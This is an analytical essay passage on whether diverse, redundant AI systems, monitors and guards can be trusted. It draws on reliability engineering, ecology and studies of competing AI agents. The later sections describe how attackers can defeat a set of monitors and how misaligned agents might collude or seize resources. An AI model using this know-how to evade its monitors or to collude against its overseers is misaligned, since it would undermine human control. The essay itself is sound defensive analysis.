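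Rentschler and Roberts had more success with known answers. When the judge saw the correct answer to 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy no longer collapsed, and 1 per cent was enough to prevent most of the damage. The model probably couldn't tell which problems the judge had answers to, so a stock phrase that worked elsewhere could be heavily penalised on those. A weakness shared by the judges could also mislead a fourth language model, but it doesn't make a known answer wrong. Known answers are easy to supply in school mathematics, but often nobody has one for a question such as whether a long and complicated plan is safe.

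## Whether the rate of joint failure can be known

Designers use several different systems when they cannot verify that any one of them is safe. But to trust the set, they have to know how often its members fail together, and that may be as hard to establish as the safety of a single system. If so, the argument for diversity is circular. This problem arises even if every case is random and nobody is searching for a shared weakness.

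### How many tests it takes

Suppose a combined system fails with probability *p* on each case, and testers run it on *n* random cases like those it will handle in use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about e^−3, or 5 per cent, when *p* is 3/*n*. If they see no failure, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

To support a claim that the joint failure rate is at most one in a million, evaluators need about three million cases without a joint failure. If one occurs, they need about 4.7 million cases in total. These numbers do not depend on how many models the system contains, because the calculation uses only the record of failures.

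Running a language model on three million cases is easy, but somebody has to decide which answers were wrong. At five minutes per case, checking them would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years for one person working full time. Checking only the cases where the models disagree would be much quicker, but it would miss every case on which they all make the same mistake.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the tester had no opinion about its reliability beforehand, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Such a tester would need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. A tester who wants even odds of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must start out practically believing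 that the program will run for a million.

A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will be safe enough. If all *n* of its earlier systems met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier tests, because a repair can introduce a fault that those tests could not have revealed. Retraining an AI model weakens the evidence from tests of its old versions for the same reason.

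### Why testing the parts separately is not enough

Redundancy could shorten the testing needed to establish a very low failure rate, provided that the redundant versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft computer that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of more than a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Suppose instead that three versions vote once a second, and that each fails on one execution in a million. About five weeks of testing could establish that failure rate for each version. If the versions fail independently, the system fails in about one hour in 100 million.

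Unless the versions are assumed to fail independently, the same three failure rates are compatible with a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about one hour in 200. The actual rate depends on how often two versions fail together. The system fails at least as often as any pair of its versions fails together, so a very reliable system needs very rare joint failures. Testers can confirm that joint failures are that rare only by testing for as long as they would have tested a single program.

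A long test can easily miss joint failures. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for a hundred years would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might conclude that the versions fail independently, and calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Experiments can therefore refute independence but not confirm it at very low failure rates. Knight and Leveson could refute it because their students' programs failed together often enough to count. Butler and Finelli also consider whether a formula could predict joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. Nobody could derive such a formula from physics, because programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and checking it experimentally would take even more testing than checking one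 system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that earlier projects do not help much either, because ten projects with few joint failures leave considerable doubt about the eleventh.

### Testing a self-driving car

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies these calculations to the part of a self-driving car that recognises other road users. It starts from German accident figures for 2019, which imply at least 250 million kilometres of driving for each fatal accident. The table uses the paper's most favourable assumptions.

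| Assumption | Camera images to label |
|---|---|
| One image every 10 metres for 250 million kilometres | 25 billion |
| Three times as many, for 95 per cent confidence | 75 billion |
| The car must be ten times safer than a human driver | 750 billion |
| Errors of perception may use up only half the permitted risk | 1.5 trillion |

Labelling the images at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost around 1.2 trillion euros, about a third of the country's economic output that year. The least favourable assumptions require 23,000 trillion images. Labelling only the images that contain other road users would be cheaper, but fatal accidents involving autopilots have begun in situations that looked harmless to people.

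Suppose instead that the car has two perception systems and an accident happens only if both fail. The target in the table is one fatal error in 5 billion kilometres. If the systems fail independently, each can fail as often as once in about 70,000 kilometres and still meet the target, since 70,000 × 70,000 is about 5 billion. Testing both to that standard takes only 52 million images, which would cost about 40 million euros to label.

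Even a very small correlation between the two systems' failures greatly increases the testing needed. By the formula for two systems, if the correlation is 0.01, they fail together about a hundredth as often as each one fails. Each can then fail at most once in 50 million kilometres. Testing both takes about 37 billion images, which is about 700 times as many as if their failures were independent, but about a fortieth of the number needed to test the car directly.

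To rely on the figure of 52 million, the designers would have to show that the correlation is below about 1 in 70,000. An estimate of a correlation from *n* cases has a random error of around 1/√*n*, so the error becomes that small only after about 5 billion kilometres. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about three times that distance, so testing for independence would require roughly as much driving as testing the whole car directly.

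Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of small networks that recognised handwritten letters or sorted tiny photographs into ten categories. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training the networks on separate data reduced these to about 0.58 and 0.66, while changing the network design had almost no effect. The researchers then penalised networks during training for making mistakes together. A mild penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent.

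These networks made mistakes far too often for use in a car, and the experiments did not compare physically different sensors, such as cameras and radar, which might fail together less often. But multiplying two sensors' failure rates would give nearly the right joint failure rate only if the correlation between their failures were thousands of times lower than any found in these experiments.

### A backup that may be perfect

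The best way to avoid this circularity is to make one of the two systems very simple. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call each system a channel and assume that either can prevent harm by itself. Channel A is complex and certain to fail sometimes, while channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning it is so simple that it may never fail. They had in mind the Sizewell B reactor, which had a main shutdown system of about 100,000 lines of code and a backup with no software.

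Write *p*_A for the probability that A fails on a random case, and *p*_B for the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one case on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the two channels never fail together. A joint failure therefore requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
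3. B's perfection or imperfection is a fact about its whole design and is the same on every case. Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make today's case any harder for A.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

Step 3 does not work when both channels certainly have faults, because cases vary in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee described.

If A fails on 1 case in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the joint failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 300,000 cases without a failure to establish that rate directly, but only about 3,000 to establish A's rate.

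The figure for B has to come from B's simplicity, from proofs that its program does what it should, and from close scrutiny of the requirements, because testing alone cannot provide it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, though they admit that nobody has much experience assessing such a probability. The reply therefore depends on verifying something, or nearly verifying it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no software problem small and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. Verified programs such as seL4 now exist, and AI is greatly reducing the work of writing such proofs.

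The two probabilities are also uncertain, and an assessor who is wrong about one may be wrong about both. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the task well or badly. If they understood it well, *p*_A is 0.0002 and *p*_B is 0.002. If they understood it badly, both are nine times higher. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in 100,000, but multiplying the probabilities within each case and then averaging the results gives a figure 64 per cent higher.

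Littlewood and Povyakalo address this problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. One of their rules is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that *p*_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that *p*_B is, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the joint rate is below 1 in 100 million. This needs no assumption of independence, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5 + 10 per cent. The rule puts no limit on the failure rate if either claim is wrong.

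Littlewood and Rushby instead add an allowance for causes that would make both channels fail, such as a misunderstood requirement. They suggest 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. In the first example, this doubles the bound to about 2 in 100,000. If A's failure rate and B's probability of imperfection were each 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the allowance would keep the total just above 1 in 100,000, and improving either channel further would hardly lower it.

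A backup that works exactly as designed can still do harm if it checks for the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank for a while. A monitor was designed to treat any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset when the aircraft really did roll that fast. A backup that can intervene by itself therefore needs a low rate of false alarms as well as missed dangers, unless false alarms do little harm.

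### Simple guards around AI systems

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, extend this approach to AI. They would put the AI in channel A, assume little or nothing about its reliability, and surround it with conventional programs that engineers can thoroughly check. For example, an AI might fly a drone while an ordinary navigation program checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it leaves. This check requires only the drone's position, not an understanding of the AI's decisions.

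Conventional engineering also lets developers conclude more from the same amount of testing. Someone who is already 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and then sees it run for *n* hours without failure, can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Developers can also release only a few copies at first. If those copies will run for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and that year's experience then supports a larger release. But the initial confidence comes from knowing in detail how the system works, and nobody knows in detail how a large neural network works.

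A guard for a self-driving car is harder to build than one for the drone, because it has to know where the other road users are. Recognising them reliably usually takes machine learning, so the guard has the same weakness it was meant to compensate for. Automatic emergency braking needs much less, but it is crude. In American tests, current systems helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

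Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers of protection. A second AI system, different from the main one, watches for danger and handles most problems smoothly, for instance by changing lanes. If both systems miss something, a simple, thoroughly checked guard brakes. The safety claim depends on this guard, so nobody has to know exactly how often the two AI systems fail together. Their diversity only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Using diversity this way, when nobody can measure its benefit precisely, is sensible only where a simple guard can detect every serious danger.

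General-purpose language models seldom meet that condition. Their dangers depend on what people use them for, which the developer cannot list in advance. A guard on a model that rewrites text may have no way to tell whether the user is a student polishing an essay in a second language or one disguising a copied essay. The guard would need reliable information about the situation, which at present only another AI model could provide. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the probability that such a guard is imperfect is close to 1, so the bound on joint failure is barely lower than the main model's failure rate.

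The prospects are better when a general-purpose model does a specific job. If it writes a plan, a schedule or a proof, a conventional program may be able to check the result without knowing how the model produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers of general-purpose models make it easy for others to add such guards to their applications. For example, someone who uses a language model to pay invoices could add a few lines of code that block any payment above a set amount. That guard might well be perfect, but it would not stop payment of a fraudulent invoice for a smaller amount.

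### Finding shared mistakes without knowing the answers

Where no simple guard exists, people still need to estimate how often their models are wrong together, usually without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to get part of that estimate from contradictions. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and each model judges each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim.

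Suppose that two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. From these contradictions alone, we can tell that the models share an error on at least 6 per cent of the pairs. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and cannot be told apart from correct ones without an answer key.

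The method gives a minimum for the rate of shared error, but a designer who wants to rely on two models needs a maximum. The models' answers guarantee only one maximum, the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, since all of those shared answers might be false. In tests with 15 open models on several sets of claims, this maximum was typically between 71 and 94 per cent, while the true rate of shared error was between 2 and 33 per cent. The method can therefore show that a pair of models is unsafe but never that it is safe, just as Butler and Finelli's testers could disprove independence but not establish it.

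How much the check reveals depends on how the models make their mistakes. When the models answered in text, the check found between 71 and 98 per cent of their shared errors, depending on the set of claims, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for that tendency, the range was 30 to 78 per cent. Training models to answer such pairs consistently would lower the figure further, since a consistent model can still be wrong. The models would then look better on the check without necessarily sharing fewer errors.

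With an answer key, the researchers could also test the common advice to pair models from different families. They used two kinds of probe to read the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time, and pairs from different families 8.9 per cent. With the other, the rates were 8.4 and 8.9 per cent, so mixing families did not help. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a designer would do much better to measure particular pairs than to choose them by family.

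Mixing families helped so little partly because the models made many mistakes, and a lower correlation helps less when error rates are high. Mixing would help more with more reliable models, but still not much. If two models each failed on 1 case in 100, and mixing families lowered their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 as it did with the first kind of probe, their joint failure rate would fall by about a quarter, compared with 97 per cent if their failures were independent.

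Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. Between 31 and 48 per cent of the tenth of claims that it ranked as most suspicious were false, compared with 5 to 18 per cent of claims picked at random. Such a ranking would help human checkers decide which claims to examine. But a probe trained only to recognise true statements did even better, and reading both models gave no advantage over reading the better one. The detector did much worse on kinds of claim that were not in its training data, and for those kinds people would have the least other evidence about how often the models fail together.

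## What ecology shows about diversity and stability

Ecologists have decades of records of how groups of different species cope when conditions change. For example, the grasses in a meadow all feed a cow, and if one grass does badly in a dry year, the others may make up for it. Whether they do depends on how often the grasses fail together, and the same is true of AI models.

### The insurance hypothesis

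In 1999, Yachi and Loreau expressed this idea mathematically as the insurance hypothesis. Having many species insures an ecosystem against changing conditions because some species keep functioning when others fail.

Suppose that every grass has the same average yield, and that each one's yield varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half that average. If the yields of any two grasses have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the total yield of *k* grasses, as a fraction of its average, is

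0.5 × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*).

This is the formula behind the effective number of votes, applied to years instead of test questions.

| Number of species | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Always rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 28% | 50% |

When the correlation between species is 0.3, going from ten species to a hundred makes the total only slightly steadier. Correlations can also be negative, for instance when a drought weakens one grass and leaves more space for another. Two grasses with a correlation of −0.5 reduce the variance to 25 per cent of what a single species would give for the same average total, the same reduction as four independent species.

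Yachi and Loreau found that diversity can raise the average yield as well as steady it. Suppose one grass, planted across a whole field, produces 10 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, and another does the opposite. If each always covers half the field, the total is 7 tonnes every year. If the grass that suits the year takes over the whole field, the total is 10. In a meadow, competition can cause this takeover on its own. A set of AI models needs a router, a program that picks the right model, and the routers Chen tested were poor at it.

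The more species' responses vary, the fewer species it takes before adding another no longer raises the average. A few very different species can therefore raise it as much as many similar ones.

### Response diversity

*Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues, 2003) defines response diversity as the range of reactions to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. Counting species doesn't measure this range.

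If a pasture has twenty kinds of grass, all with shallow roots, a drought that dries out the top layer of soil kills all of them. A pasture with only three kinds of plant, one of them deep-rooted, still has something for the cows to eat. The second pasture has fewer species but more response diversity to drought. In a flood, the deep roots might make no difference.

Bad weather usually affects a whole region, so neighbouring populations tend to rise and fall together, which ecologists call the Moran effect. *Assessing spatial covariance among time series of abundance* gives examples of differences that weaken this effect. In one, coastal and mountain populations of Californian checkerspot butterflies feed on different plants, which give them different levels of drought tolerance.

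Response diversity is always relative to a particular disturbance, so a set of AI models is diverse only with respect to a particular failure. Tieman and Markou cite this ecological work as their reason for seeking the kind of difference that predicts shared mistakes.

### Salmon in Alaska and Idaho

The best-known measurement of such insurance comes from Bristol Bay in Alaska, where fishermen catch about 25 million sockeye salmon in an average year. The fish return to breed in the lake or stream where they hatched, so the bay has several hundred separate populations. Scientific American's *Taking Stock in Diversity* describes how they differ. Males that breed in deep lakes grow large humps, while those in shallow streams are slim, since a hump above the water would attract bears. Some populations spend one year in fresh water before going to sea and others two, and the populations return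 at different times of the season.

Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, analysed five decades of data on salmon returns. They found that the total number of returning fish varied 2.2 times less than it would if all the salmon belonged to one uniform population. Ecologists call this a portfolio effect, after investors' practice of spreading money over many assets.

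About five fully independent populations would achieve the same 2.2-fold reduction (2.2² = 4.84) if each varied as much as the imagined uniform one. By that measure, several hundred real populations are equivalent to about five independent ones, much as Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two votes.

Schindler and colleagues estimate that even this modest reduction cuts the frequency of fishery closures by a factor of ten, from once every two or three years with a uniform population to once every 25. Managers close the fishery only in the worst years, when too few fish return, and a wider spread in returns makes such years much more common. The estimate comes from a model, though, since there is no uniform Bristol Bay to compare with the real one.

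The effect was visible on a small scale in the 2026 season, when the Naknek River had its smallest run since 1998 while the Egegik and Ugashik rivers had big returns (KNBA, *Bristol Bay comes off decade of historic runs*, 2026).

Populations can also lose their independence. *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than 90 per cent of Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin, in the north-western United States, became more synchronised with one another over 40 years. Releases of hatchery fish, which tend to make populations more alike, increased over the same period. The Bristol Bay populations showed no general change in synchrony.

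Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, split the variance of each region's total catchable run into a part from fluctuations in individual rivers' runs and a part from rivers rising and falling together. The second part made up 87 per cent of the variance in the Snake River basin and 45 per cent even in Bristol Bay. Spreading risk over more rivers cannot remove a cause that affects them all, such as a change in the ocean. Chinook runs in Alaska were about 2.5 times as reliable as those further south, but the southern rivers also have more dams and more people around them, so diversity may explain only part of the difference.

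### Mixed rice and uniform corn

Crops provide better-controlled evidence, because researchers can plant diverse and uniform fields side by side. Farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, grow a valuable sticky rice that is very susceptible to blast, a fungal disease. In 1998 and 1999 they planted it among a blast-resistant hybrid, with one row of sticky rice after every four rows of the hybrid, or every six in some fields. The mixture covered 812 hectares in 1998, all the rice fields of five townships, and 3,342 hectares in ten townships in 1999.

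At each survey site, Youyong Zhu and colleagues divided a field into three plots, one with a mixture of sticky and hybrid rice and one with each variety alone. Their paper, *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000), reports that blast on the sticky rice was 94 per cent less severe in the mixture. By the end of the second year, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide against it. A chapter in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) reports that the mixed fields produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than fields of the hybrid alone.

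The arrangement of the plants was crucial. In an earlier trial, the researchers had given each small field its own variety, and the disease was still severe in the fields with susceptible rice. The row pattern, which the farmers came up with themselves, probably works mainly because susceptible plants stand further apart, so more of the spores from a diseased plant land on plants they cannot infect. The mixture was also mostly resistant rice, so its success shows that strong members can shield a few weak ones, but not that equally weak members can protect one another.

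By 1970, about 85 to 90 per cent of American corn carried the same trait, Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which prevents a plant from producing working pollen. Companies produce hybrid seed by crossing two lines of corn, and they have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen, but breeding mother plants with the trait was cheaper. The hybrid seed carried the trait too, because plants inherit the genes in their cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from the mother.

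A new strain of fungus severely damaged corn with this trait. The resulting epidemic, southern corn leaf blight, destroyed about 16 per cent of the national crop, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15 per cent, worth a billion dollars at the time.

The crop was diverse in other ways. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes a spring 1970 warning from a scientist named Hooker that breeders used many inbred lines but that the cytoplasm was "essentially uniform". A farmer who bought several hybrids from different companies would probably have had the same weakness in all of them.

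Researchers had already had a clear warning from experiments on a related disease. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes how researchers planted pairs of inbred corn lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. The lines with the Texas trait were susceptible and those without it were resistant. Because the lines in each pair otherwise matched, the comparison identified the cytoplasm as the source of the susceptibility. Researchers could run similar comparisons on AI models by changing one ingredient at a time, such as a dataset or a training method, though training large models this way would be expensive.

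The epidemic lasted only a year, because seed companies could go back to pulling tassels. An older method that people still know how to use is also a form of diversity, and it's especially valuable when a shared weakness is hard to foresee.

### Enemies that evolve

Disease is a closer parallel to adversarial optimisation than drought is, because a fungus or virus can evolve in response to its host's defences. In the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt discusses the worry that crop mixtures will favour new strains able to overcome several kinds of resistance at once. Limited field observations had not shown this happening quickly, but neither mathematical models nor experiments had settled the question.

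van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, tested the effect of diversity on an evolving enemy directly. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR. When a virus attacks, a bacterium can store a short piece of the virus's DNA, called a spacer, and pass it on to its descendants. The immune system then recognises viruses with matching DNA and destroys them. A virus can escape if a single mutation changes the stretch that the spacer matches.

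The researchers grew 48 strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, all immune to the same virus, each alone and in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 and 48 strains. They then added the virus and tested over three days whether it had evolved to overcome the immunity.

Viruses that could escape the immunity appeared within two days in 43 of the 48 single-strain populations. Escape became rarer as the number of strains increased, and the researchers found no escape viruses in the mixtures of 24 and 48 strains. The mixtures of 48 reliably drove the virus extinct.

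A mixture might have done well only because it was more likely to include one of the five strains that the virus never overcame. To check this, van Houte and colleagues compared each mixture with its best member grown alone. The mixtures had a growth advantage of about 50 per cent. Panels of AI models, by contrast, have often done worse than their best member.

Much of the benefit comes from the number of separate mutations the virus needs. Suppose that one virus in a million carries any given mutation. In a population of a billion, about 1,000 viruses would then have the mutation that defeats a particular strain, but there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that even one would have two particular mutations.

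Evolution usually overcomes such odds by accumulating mutations one at a time. A virus with the first mutation multiplies, and its many descendants then have a good chance of producing the second. Mixing the strains can prevent this because a virus that enters a bacterium it cannot infect is destroyed. Suppose that each successful infection releases 20 viruses that reach new bacteria. In a single-strain population, all 20 descendants of a virus with the right mutation can infect their targets. In an equal mixture of 6 strains that each require a different mutation, about 3 of the 20 succeed, so the mutant still spreads. In a mixture of 24, fewer than one succeeds on average, so the mutant will probably die out before any of its descendants acquires a second mutation.

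All this depends on the virus needing a different mutation to infect each strain. Some viruses carry a gene that disables the CRISPR system, and van Houte and colleagues found that such a virus persisted however many strains were in the mixture. When the CRISPR strains competed with bacteria that kept the virus out through an altered surface, the virus wiped out single strains and mixtures of 48 about equally often. The 48 strains had different spacers but the same machinery for using them. Similarly, several monitors might recognise different signs of danger and still all fail against an input that exploits a weakness common to language models.

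Diversity can also help attackers. *Effects of Phage Genetic Diversity on CRISPR-Immunity Evolution* reports that genetically diverse virus populations overcame CRISPR immunity more easily. Testing a set of defences against only one kind of attack can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

### When complexity destabilises

Ecologists have disagreed about whether diversity makes ecosystems more stable. Allesina's *Stability of large ecological communities* traces the debate to two papers. In 1955, Robert MacArthur argued that a food web with more species should be more stable because energy can reach consumers through several channels. In 1972, Robert May showed mathematically that adding species can reduce stability.

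May imagined a community of *S* species at equilibrium. Each species affects any other with probability *C*, and these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Left to itself, each species returns to its usual numbers at a rate *d* after a small disturbance. Allesina and Tang (2012) give the condition under which a large community of this kind is stable:

σ√(*SC*) < *d*.

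The product *SC* is roughly the number of other species that affect a given species. With *d* at 1 and σ at 0.2, the community is stable if this number is below 25. If the effects are twice as strong, the limit falls to about 6. Above the limit, a small disturbance to one species can spread through the others and grow.

May's result is compatible with the insurance hypothesis, because a community's total can be steady while its individual populations are not. In grassland experiments, adding species has made the total mass of plants steadier but individual populations less steady. Real species also don't interact at random. Allesina and Tang extended May's calculation and found that communities of predators and prey can be stable at greater complexity than random ones, while communities whose members help or compete with each other are less stable. When prey become more numerous, predators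 multiply and bring their numbers back down, whereas two species that help each other can amplify a change.

The number and strength of the connections between AI systems may therefore matter as much for safety as the number of systems. Monitors that examine the same output without access to one another's verdicts have no such connections, so May's result is no reason to avoid adding more of them. The result is more relevant to agents that trade, exchange messages and react to one another, but the formula describes only small disturbances near an equilibrium, and such agents may never reach one.

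### Where AI systems differ from ecosystems

The insurance hypothesis is about a total, such as the amount of fish in a bay or grass in a field. A species that fails adds nothing to the total, and other species may make up the loss. This is a good model for a hospital that uses several AI systems so that one faulty update doesn't stop all its work.

But an AI system might fail by doing something destructive instead of doing nothing, and ecosystems have little protection against that. After the Second World War, an introduced species, the brown tree snake, wiped out most of Guam's native forest birds despite their variety. If AI systems act separately and one of them could cause a catastrophe, we can learn almost nothing about the risk from how steady their average performance is.

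Ecosystems also persist through losses that would be unacceptable in a safety system. Individual plants and animals die constantly, and whole populations can disappear while the ecosystem as a whole stays healthy. Even a long record of stability can mislead. Anderson examined hundreds of records of bird, mammal, insect and fish numbers for a thesis and found strong evidence of extreme, unexpected events in only about 3 to 5 per cent of cases.

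The virus experiment is more relevant to monitors that an attacker is trying to defeat, but two of its conditions often don't hold for AI. Each escape mutation worked only against bacteria with the matching spacer, but a single harmful input can work on many language models. A failed infection also destroyed the virus, while someone whose input fails can usually try another unless the defender blocks them.

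The largest difference is that viruses search blindly, while people and advanced AI systems can plan. A planner can work out one change at a time and keep each part of the solution until the rest is ready, even if the parts are useless by themselves. For example, a bicycle lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can open the lock in at most 40 tries. In the mixtures of 24 and 48 strains, a virus with one part of the solution gained too little to survive, whereas a person could record that part and keep working on the rest.

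The number of separate changes an attacker must make is therefore still a useful measure of a defence, provided that attackers cannot find the changes one at a time. A system with several monitors can make this harder by reporting only whether it accepted an input, not which monitors objected or how strongly. Training a model against the monitors' average score makes it easier, because the model earns a higher reward for each monitor it fools. Hiding the individual verdicts also does not work if attackers can download the monitors and test each one in private.

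## Populations of different AI agents acting separately

Some people propose having many AI agents with different goals act separately. Safety would come from the agents competing with and checking one another, as rival companies or countries sometimes do. No vote, filter or guard would connect the agents, so one failure could be enough to cause harm. The proposal therefore works only if the other agents can contain the one that fails.

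### A balance between misaligned agents

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, give an explicit version of the argument. They recommend "agentic neurodivergence", meaning competing AIs whose goals differ from one another's and only partly match people's. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A generally intelligent AI must be able to carry out any computation, so two limits rule out any guarantee that it is aligned with human values: Turing's halting problem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, by which any sufficiently expressive formal system leaves some true statements unprovable.
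2. People should therefore expect misalignment and manage it.
3. If *n* agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially as *n* grows.
4. Competition then keeps any one agent from dominating, and people can side with whichever agents are closest to human interests.

Gödel's and Turing's theorems imply that no method can check every possible system. They don't imply that every system is misaligned, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call misalignment inevitable. The advice to plan for misalignment is still sensible if misalignment is only likely.

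If the agents are independent, the probability that all of them are harmful does fall exponentially as more are added, but having different goals does not make them independent. An agent with the goal of curing diseases and one with the goal of winning at chess might both benefit from taking over a data centre. Adding independent agents also makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, which the calculation leaves out. Safety then depends on whether the others can stop that agent. On this point, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rely on an analogy with ecosystems, but ecosystems often cannot stop a destructive newcomer.

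They also argue that AIs cannot be reliably aligned with one another, so people will always be able to find allies among them. Their proof, another reduction from the halting problem, shows that no general method can predict whether an agent's answers will settle. But this is no reason to think that agents won't converge, and current language models already give the same wrong answers to many questions.

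### Debates between models

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having language models debate ten topics, including euthanasia, free speech and how to stop people exploiting the natural world. One group consisted of models they classed as proprietary, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A human expert joined these debates and tried to change the models' positions, for example by questioning the intrinsic value of human life. The other group consisted of open models, which anyone can download. The researchers prompted two of these to act as provocateurs, one by making aggressive, contrarian arguments and the other by proposing extreme solutions, such as government by AI to protect nature.

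Software scored the stability of each model's opinion from the meaning of its comments (40 per cent of the score), the complexity of the text (30 per cent) and its emotional tone (30 per cent). If the score fell below a threshold, the software recorded a change of opinion. It attributed the change to a provocateur if that provocateur had just said something similar, or if changes in the provocateur's arguments had tended to come before such falls.

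| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | One human | Two AI models |
| Clusters of similar comments, at the peak | 5 | More than 12 |
| Opinion changes blamed on provocateurs, for a typical affected model and topic | 1 to 2 | Up to 3 to 5 |

Both groups stayed polite, and most models favoured protecting people. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models are more diverse and easier to steer. They point out that the restrictions that make proprietary models hard to sway could also make a misaligned one hard to correct.

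The experiment cannot show that openness caused the difference. The groups faced different provocateurs, and the open group had more members, which alone would tend to produce more clusters. The classification is also doubtful. Llama was in the proprietary group although Meta lets people download it, and the human swayed it more than any other model in that group. The stability score may also count a model as changing its mind when it only moves from a general, optimistic point to a detailed, pessimistic one in favour of the same policy.

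Even a perfect comparison of this kind would be weak evidence about safety, because the models only talked. None of them controlled any resources or carried out a harmful plan, so none had to stop another. The open models' susceptibility to persuasion is not clearly reassuring, because agents that are easily persuaded to drop a harmful plan may also be easily persuaded to adopt one. Two of these models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, agreed particularly often with the provocateurs.

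### Making collusion a losing strategy

Agents with different goals might still cooperate against people if they all gained from it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent this. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make secret cooperation easier or harder, even for self-interested AIs far more intelligent than people.

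| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many |
| Defectors | Some can refuse without spoiling it | It fails unless all take part |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any two can talk freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone and they see little |
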